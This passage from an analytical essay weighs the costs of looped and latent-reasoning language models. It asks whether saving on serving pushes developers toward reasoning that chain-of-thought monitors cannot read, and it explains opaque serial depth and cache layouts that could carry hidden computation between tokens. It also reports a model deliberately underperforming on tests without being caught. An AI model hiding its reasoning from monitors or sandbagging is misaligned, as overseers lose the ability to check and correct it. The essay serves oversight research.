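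Only OpenAI could separate these effects. It would have to train two versions of Astra on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare their accuracy, tokens per task and accelerator time on the same servers.

### Looped models that outsiders can run

Researchers can get closer to such a test with models whose weights are public. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs all 22 of its layers twice. According to Raschka, about a quarter of its 3 billion parameters belong to the embedding and output layers, which run only once. The embedding layer, which takes up half of that quarter, does almost no arithmetic because it only looks up a vector for each token. The rest of the model uses about 4.9 billion parameters' worth of arithmetic per token, compared with 2.6 billion if the 22 layers ran once, so looping multiplies the arithmetic by about 1.9. To match the speed of a single-pass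 model of the same dimensions for a single user with a short context, Nanbeige would have to write at most 54% as many tokens.

Looping does save memory for weights. An unlooped model with 44 separate layers of the same size would need about 5.25 billion parameters, so Nanbeige stores 43% fewer. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which would have halved the cache, but the model performed worse, so they kept the caches separate. They also found that a third pass improved quality only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

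Ouro's weights are also public, but Raschka notes that its standard code on Hugging Face computes every loop before choosing which loop's output to use. Early exit would therefore save no time with that code, just as with vLLM.

Among the larger looped models, newer ones seem to run fewer loops. Huginn trained with an average of 32, Ouro uses four, and Loopie uses two. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, with 2 billion active for each token, and an AI-written literature summary in the essay on Astra describes it as the largest looped model so far. If Astra runs only a few loops, serving tests on Nanbeige or Loopie would be a better guide to its costs than tests on Huginn.

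## Whether serving cost pushes developers toward reasoning that cannot be read

A developer pays for training a model once but for serving it every time it answers, so small savings per answer can eventually add up to more than a large training bill. Whether that pushes developers away from readable text depends on which latent designs they can train and how much those designs save compared with written reasoning that is already short.

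### The commercial case for latent reasoning

At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, an 8,000-token chain costs a customer 40 cents. Ten million such chains a day would cost $4 million, or about $1.5 billion a year. The provider's own cost is presumably much lower. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the same chains would take about $10,000 of accelerator time a day. Both costs grow with use. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) gives inference's growing share of computing as one reason to study looped models.

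Speed is another reason, because more hardware couldn't cut the wait for the chain in the earlier example below about 8 seconds.

Competition could spread a cheaper design quickly, since researchers publish their latent methods and the weights of several looped models. The blog post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, from the research group Aether, collects arguments on both sides. Its author doubts that companies would keep readable chains for long if models that reason in neuralese (long, unreadable chains of vectors) turned out to be much more capable. A commenter on the post expects every AI company to adopt such a breakthrough once it has dealt with the immediate problems in the model's behavior.

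Reinforcement learning adds to the pressure because shorter chains also save on training, where the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. In the earlier batch of 64, generating an 8,000-token chain takes 1.8 seconds of accelerator time. Learning from it takes about six operations per parameter and token, or 0.39 seconds at peak speed. At these ideal speeds, generation accounts for more than four-fifths of the total time.

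A vector can also hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers can hold 65,536 bits. But a model may not use the extra capacity. When Zou and colleagues replaced HybridAgent's latent vectors with the nearest ordinary tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only one or two percentage points.

### Why text is easier to train

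In an online exchange about why latent reasoning hasn't displaced text, a commenter argued that the two need caches of similar size at inference and that the real obstacle is training. The article's author agreed and corrected it.

People have written down a great deal of reasoning, and a model learns to imitate it before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then only has to make the useful kinds of text more likely. No comparable collection of continuous thoughts exists, so a model has to invent its own, and it must still translate them into ordinary language to write an essay or an email. For these reasons, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning that small steps away from it make a model worse, even if a very different way of reasoning would be better.

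Text is also faster to train on because a model can process a whole written chain in parallel. The 8-billion-parameter model can process 8,000 tokens this way in 0.13 seconds at peak speed. Computing 8,000 continuous thoughts one after another would take about 14 times as much accelerator time, even in a batch of 64.

The lost parallelism matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model already generates its attempts one token at a time. According to the Aether post, developers until recently spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining (learning to predict text) as on later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts. If that trend continues, the objection will apply to a shrinking share of training computation. But common reinforcement-learning methods raise the probability of tokens that led to a correct answer, and Coconut's vectors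 have no such probabilities. HybridAgent shows that developers can work around this in a model that mixes text with latent steps.

A long sequential path also limits how much data a developer can use. Training runs rarely last more than six months, and each update takes longer when more steps must run in order. Processing more examples per update compensates for this, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples teach the model little.

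Readable chains have business value too. Developers read them to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and customers use them to improve their prompts where the provider shows them. The post also cites OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models on written reasoning, and Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which monitor a model's output as it appears. Another commenter suggests that a model could insert corrections into its own chain, continue from there, and train on the result if it is better. It's unclear whether a model could do the same with vectors.

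These objections apply most strongly to long chains of continuous thoughts. A looped model can learn from ordinary text, processing all the tokens of an example in parallel, so the main question is whether the benefit of its loops justifies the extra compute.

### What a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), who also developed continuous depth batching, measured this in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* They trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but the looped models stored fewer layers because they reused some. A four-loop model, for example, had two initial layers, a shared block of four layers that ran four times, and two final layers. Models of the same width therefore needed about the same arithmetic and cache per token, whatever their loop count.

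They then fitted one formula to the prediction error $L$ of all the models:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + R^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number in the shared block, $R$ the loop count and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the data. The exponent $\varphi$ (phi) measures the value of looping. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the extra runs would add nothing if it were 0.

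The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four runs of a block are therefore equivalent to $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks, but require as much computation as four. In the researchers' example, a four-loop model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion.

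The same ratio applies to serving. The unlooped model of equal quality does 58% as much arithmetic per token, so the looped model must write at most 58% as many tokens to keep its total arithmetic from exceeding the unlooped model's. The table applies the formula to the other loop counts. Its last column uses a higher exponent, 0.65, which the researchers obtained by adding hyperconnections, which carry several mixed streams of information between loops.

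| Loops | Layers stored | Break-even chain length, exponent 0.46 | Break-even chain length, exponent 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 12 | 75% | 83% |
| 4 | 8 | 58% | 69% |
| 8 | 6 | 46% | 59% |

On a busy server with long chains, the limit is looser because cache reads matter more than arithmetic. The four-loop model in the example is about 1.3 times as wide as the unlooped model of equal quality, so each of its cache entries is about 1.3 times as large. Total cache reads grow with the square of the chain's length, so the looped model breaks even on that part of the cost when its chain is about 87% as long as the unlooped model's.

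The last column may overstate the benefit of looping, because the unlooped models didn't get hyperconnections, but prediction error may understate the value of loops for reasoning. The exponent was 0.71 for reading comprehension, and the results on math word problems were too noisy to fit. Schwethelm and colleagues leave open how looping relates to reasoning. In their largest test, which used about 20 times the computation of the main experiments, the four-loop model trailed the unlooped one by about as much as before, but both were still tiny compared with commercial models.

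### Parcae and the case for looping at a fixed size

Prairie and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion because they compare models with the same number of parameters, not the same serving cost. Their Parcae models are also designed to prevent the training failures common in looped models. Each loop combines the previous loop's vector with the input, and if the learned weights amplify that vector, it grows with every loop until training breaks down. Parcae restricts those weights so that they always shrink the previous loop's vector. In one test of five learning rates, an earlier looped design trained successfully only at the lowest, while Parcae succeeded at all five. Scaling laws don't include the money a developer saves by avoiding failed runs.

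The best-known result is that a Parcae model with 770 million parameters matches an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. This holds for one of the measures that Prairie and colleagues report:

| | Transformer, 770M | Parcae, 770M | Transformer, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core (a set of benchmarks) | 22.4 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Core-Extended | 14.2 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 13.1 | 12.5 | 12.0 |

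Parcae closes 87.5% of the gap to the larger model on Core, but only a little over half of it on the other two measures.

Parcae also does more arithmetic per token. It runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so a token passes through about 3.3 times as many layers as the model stores. If the layers are all the same size, Parcae does as much arithmetic per token as an unlooped model with roughly 2.6 billion parameters, twice as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer it matches. Training Parcae takes about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as training that transformer, and would take more if the researchers didn't skip the backward pass for half of the loops.

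In another comparison, Prairie and colleagues kept both model size and training computation the same, so the unlooped model differed only in being trained on more data instead of looping. The unlooped model often scored higher when training computation was small, but at the largest amount tested, a looped model with 370 million parameters scored 20.1 on Core and the unlooped one scored 18.1. This doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, because their unlooped models could have more parameters for the same computation.

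The right comparison depends on which resource the provider is short of. On a phone, memory for weights may be the limit, and Parcae's comparison is the right one. In a data center, looping a model of fixed size uses memory that could hold more requests. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that an 80 GB accelerator can hold 105 requests of 4,000 tokens with an unlooped model of about 1.1 billion parameters, but only 16 with a model of the same size that runs its shared block eight times.

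A provider also can't keep improving quality after training by adding loops. Parcae's gains leveled off near the average loop count used in training.

### How many requests repay the training

Suppose a latent method adds $X$ dollars to the cost of training and saves $s$ dollars for every million written tokens it replaces. The provider breaks even after replacing

$$V = \frac{X}{s}$$

million tokens. If $s$ is zero or negative, as with a four-loop model whose chain is too long, no amount of use repays the training.

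Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $670,000, assuming H100s run at 40% of peak speed and cost $2 an hour each. If the latent version costs twice as much to pretrain, $X$ is another $670,000. If six continuous thoughts give answers as good as an 8,000-token chain does, replacing the chain saves about 2 seconds of accelerator time per request in the batch of 64, or 14 cents per million tokens replaced.

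The table also includes a cheaper option, fine-tuning an existing model on a billion tokens. If latent training takes 10 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, as Amos and colleagues found for 10 steps, the extra cost is about $600. The rows with 690 tokens apply if the provider has already trained the model to write much shorter chains.

| Extra training cost | Chain replaced | Saving per million tokens | Requests to break even | Time at 10 million requests a day |
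|---|---|---|---|---|
| $670,000 | 8,000 tokens | 14 cents | 600 million | 2 months |
| $670,000 | 690 tokens | 6 cents | 16 billion | 4.4 years |
| $600 | 8,000 tokens | 14 cents | 540,000 | About an hour |
| $600 | 690 tokens | 6 cents | 14 million | 1.4 days |

The Aether post argues that the cost of retraining might outweigh a slight gain in inference efficiency. The second row supports this, since a provider would probably replace the model within four years. But if a latent method could replace long chains, a large provider would recover even a doubled pretraining bill within months. A larger model wouldn't change the payback time much, because its training cost and the cost of reading its weights both grow with its size.

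Fine-tuning is too cheap for its price to have held developers back. The third row would be an obvious bargain if fine-tuning worked, but Qwen3 14B scored more than 20 percentage points lower on MATH-500 with Coconut than with written solutions. The larger expense is research that may fail, including reinforcement-learning runs long enough to test whether a model can develop good latent reasoning without examples to copy.

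### Looping a little and still writing

A provider with a fixed budget per answer can spend it on more computation for each token or on more tokens. If cost is proportional to the loop count $R$ times the number of tokens $n$, then 8,000 tokens with one loop cost the same as 4,000 with two or 2,000 with four. Let $Q(R, n)$ be the quality of the answer. At the best combination,

$$R\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial R} = n\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n},$$

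which means that 1% more loops would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens.

Nobody has measured $Q$ for a large model, but the benefit of each added loop falls quickly. With an exponent of 0.46, the second run of a block is worth 0.38 of a new block, the fourth 0.23 and the eighth 0.16, though each run takes as much compute as the first. Longer chains also bring diminishing returns, so the best design probably uses some of both. Ouro-2.6B did better on AIME with three loops than with four, and *LoopCoder-v2* found that two loops and a written chain helped more together than their separate gains would suggest.

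On a server whose speed is limited by memory access, a few loops add little time if they run in parallel, as in ByteDance's design, while every written token adds to the cache. Cost pressure alone would therefore probably lead a developer to a model that loops a few times and writes a shorter chain of thought. How much unreadable reasoning such a model can do depends on how much fits between one written token and the next.

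### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of dependent calculations that doesn't pass through something a person can read. They count depth in simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of 12, because the model can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The minimum depth of a whole model is too hard to compute, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion.

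Opaque depth is the number of serial computation steps a model performs between readable tokens. Writing more tokens does not increase this depth in an ordinary model, because the count restarts at each token. Continuous thoughts are not readable, so the count continues from one thought to the next and depth grows in proportion to the number of thoughts.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest a rule that a developer can apply before training. An output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, if the developer hasn't added new kinds of output such as vectors, and if the developer hasn't changed the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an earlier version on its blog in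 September 2026. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

The 8-billion-parameter example has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096. With up to 16,384 tokens of context, its depth is about $32 \times (48 + 14 + 17) = 2{,}528$. The table applies their rules for latent steps and loops to the designs in the earlier sections. The last column uses the Aether post's cruder count of five heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, per layer.

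| Design | Opaque serial depth | Heavy operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of any length | 2,528 | 160 |
| Ten latent tokens in the prompt, one pass | 2,528 | 160 |
| Two loops and a written chain | 5,056 | 320 |
| Four loops and a written chain | 10,112 | 640 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 15,168 | 960 |
| 8,000 continuous thoughts | 20 million | 1.3 million |

The Aether post sets its threshold for neuralese at 10,000 heavy operations without readable text, which this model would reach after about 63 continuous thoughts. Six thoughts are far below that threshold, and also below the depth of the deepest open models that write chains of thought, which Sheffield and colleagues put at no more than 17,000. But they consider modest looping significant, because doubling the depth of a large model would match years of growth in ordinary models.

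Reasoning can be unreadable even when depth is low, because depth limits how long a hidden calculation can be but doesn't determine how much of it the model writes out. RecGPT-V3's latent tokens, for example, add no depth, yet they removed about 2,730 tokens of readable text.

Some ways of saving memory sharply increase the depth of calculation a model can do without writing it out. In the plain cache layout for looped models, the first loop of a new token reads only what the first loop stored for earlier tokens. If all loops instead share one slot that holds the last loop's entries, the first loop of a new token reads the last loop's result for the previous token. A calculation can then continue from token to token through the cache without ever becoming text, and with four loops its possible length grows by about three loops for every token written. This layout cuts Ouro's cache to a quarter,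 but it could also make modest looping more like a long chain of continuous thoughts. Sheffield and colleagues cite a September 2026 post on LessWrong that raises this problem. It is a separate question whether a model would learn to use such a path, and ByteDance's design avoids creating one by sharing the first loop's entries instead.

Layers that replace attention with a running state can have a similar effect, because each token updates the state left by the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, an open model with such layers, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and they call this "somewhat concerning".

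Other ways of cutting serving cost may shorten a model's hidden calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automatic method. The two models differ in more than their use of experts, so the ratio is only suggestive, but a developer can evidently make a model cheaper to run without lengthening its hidden calculations.

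### Shorter text and the cost of monitoring

Pressure to save tokens can also make written reasoning less useful to a reader. A developer who trains for brevity typically subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token, so the model scores higher by leaving out words it doesn't need, even if a human reader does. It may also learn to do several steps in one forward pass and write down only the result. Neither change raises opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable even if aggressive length penalties have made it illegible, because they want a measure that a developer can calculate before training.

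The evidence on how far this goes is mixed. In the Nous Research comparison, gpt-oss-120b's chains were much shorter but still legible. Astra's longer chains reveal almost as much as its predecessor's, which suggests that missing text is a bigger problem than obscure text. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking sentences. When told to evade monitoring, however, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect if longer reasoning still has to be written out. None of these comparisons changed only the length penalty, so they can't show how much of the loss came from brevity.

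A provider that can learn less from a model's chain of thought may have to spend more on other checks. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behavior in all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". It doesn't give a figure or attribute the cost to Astra's shorter chains. It introduced similar monitoring inside the company as part of the safeguards for Astra's cyber capabilities, so it might have needed the system even if the chains had stayed long.

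In the running example, replacing the 8,000-token chain with six continuous thoughts would save about 2 seconds of accelerator time per request. Extra monitoring would have to take roughly that long to cancel the saving, and few monitors would. A monitor of the same size as the model can process text in parallel, so it would need about 0.14 seconds to read the prompt, the chain and the answer, which adds 7% to the 2.1 seconds needed to generate them.

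If the written chain of thought has already been shortened to 690 tokens, latent reasoning saves only 0.076 seconds. A monitor that could no longer read the chain would cancel that saving if it had to write about 770 more tokens of its own reasoning per request to compensate.
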